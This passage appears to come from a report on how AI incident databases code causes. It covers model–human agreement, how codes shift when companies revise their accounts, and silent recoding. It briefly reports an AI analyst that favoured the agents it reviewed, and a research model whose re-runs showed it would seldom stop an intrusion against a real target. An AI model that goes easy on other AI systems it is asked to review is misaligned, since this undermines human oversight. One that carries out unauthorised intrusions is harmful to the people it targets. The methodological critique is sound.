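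Two other comparisons of models with people are too small to fill the gap. In 2024, Bieringer and colleagues found that ChatGPT's tags overlapped with the human coders' by only about 0.55, against 0.71 among the humans. Current models would probably do better. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares one small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a handful of human raters on injuries from automated vehicles and on chatbot incidents. The paper calls the comparison a sanity check, and the ratings were of harm, not cause.

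Using a language model to code incidents raises another problem when they involve the same company's models. If the tool still runs on Claude when it reaches Anthropic's evaluation incidents, Claude will decide whether Claude or a human was the main cause. In METR's experience at OpenAI, an AI analyst tended to favour the agents it was reviewing, so there is good reason to have people check Claude's codes. A validation study could start with these incidents and have two human coders and the model code the same reports.

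### Revising codes when the account changes

In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as mainly an operational failure, but by September it described them as a failure of both its operations and its models. The AI Incident Database's editors linked an abridged version of the September assessment to the entries for all four incidents as the company's response. The entries on Opus 4.7 and the research model had no codes to revise. The description of the research model's incident still ends, correctly, with the model stopping once it recognised that its target was real, but Anthropic's re-runs showed that the model would seldom have stopped at that point. Someone coding from the description alone would therefore judge the model more favourably than Anthropic now does.

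The OECD monitor added a second entry for the same intrusions after the later news. The July entry's rationale was that the AI system's "use directly led to this harm", while the September entry gave the cause as a malfunction due to misconfigured test environments. The entries also list different types of harm. The monitor's explanation therefore moved towards the configuration, while Anthropic's moved towards the models. A monitor that works from clusters of news articles will tend to create duplicate entries, because fresh coverage of an old event looks like a new event.

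In the Kiro case, Amazon's denial was public before the incident had any codes. On 5 April 2026, the AI Incident Database entry had one report, from The Verge, and no codes. By 25 June, the entry had four more reports, including Amazon's post, and the MIT codes were in place. The entry does not show whether Amazon's post was part of the model's input when it assigned the code "AI". If it was not, the code is based on one side's account, and running the model again on all five reports would be an easy way to check whether the denial changes the code.

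Codes may also change without anyone announcing it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* puts 426 incidents, or 35% of the total, under malicious actors, which implies a total of about 1,217, and codes 51%, or about 620, as intentional. The AI Incident Database's 988 incidents included 283 under malicious actors and 416 coded as intentional. If the larger set contains the smaller one and the old codes stayed the same, roughly 90% of the 229 added incidents must have been coded as intentional, but only 62% as involving malicious actors. The added incidents may include an unusual number of deliberate acts outside the malicious actors category. More likely, the tool, or the model behind it, now codes intent differently. In that case, part of the apparent rise in intentional incidents comes from the change in coding, and nobody can separate that part from the rest unless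 the database keeps each old code with its date and the version of the model that assigned it.
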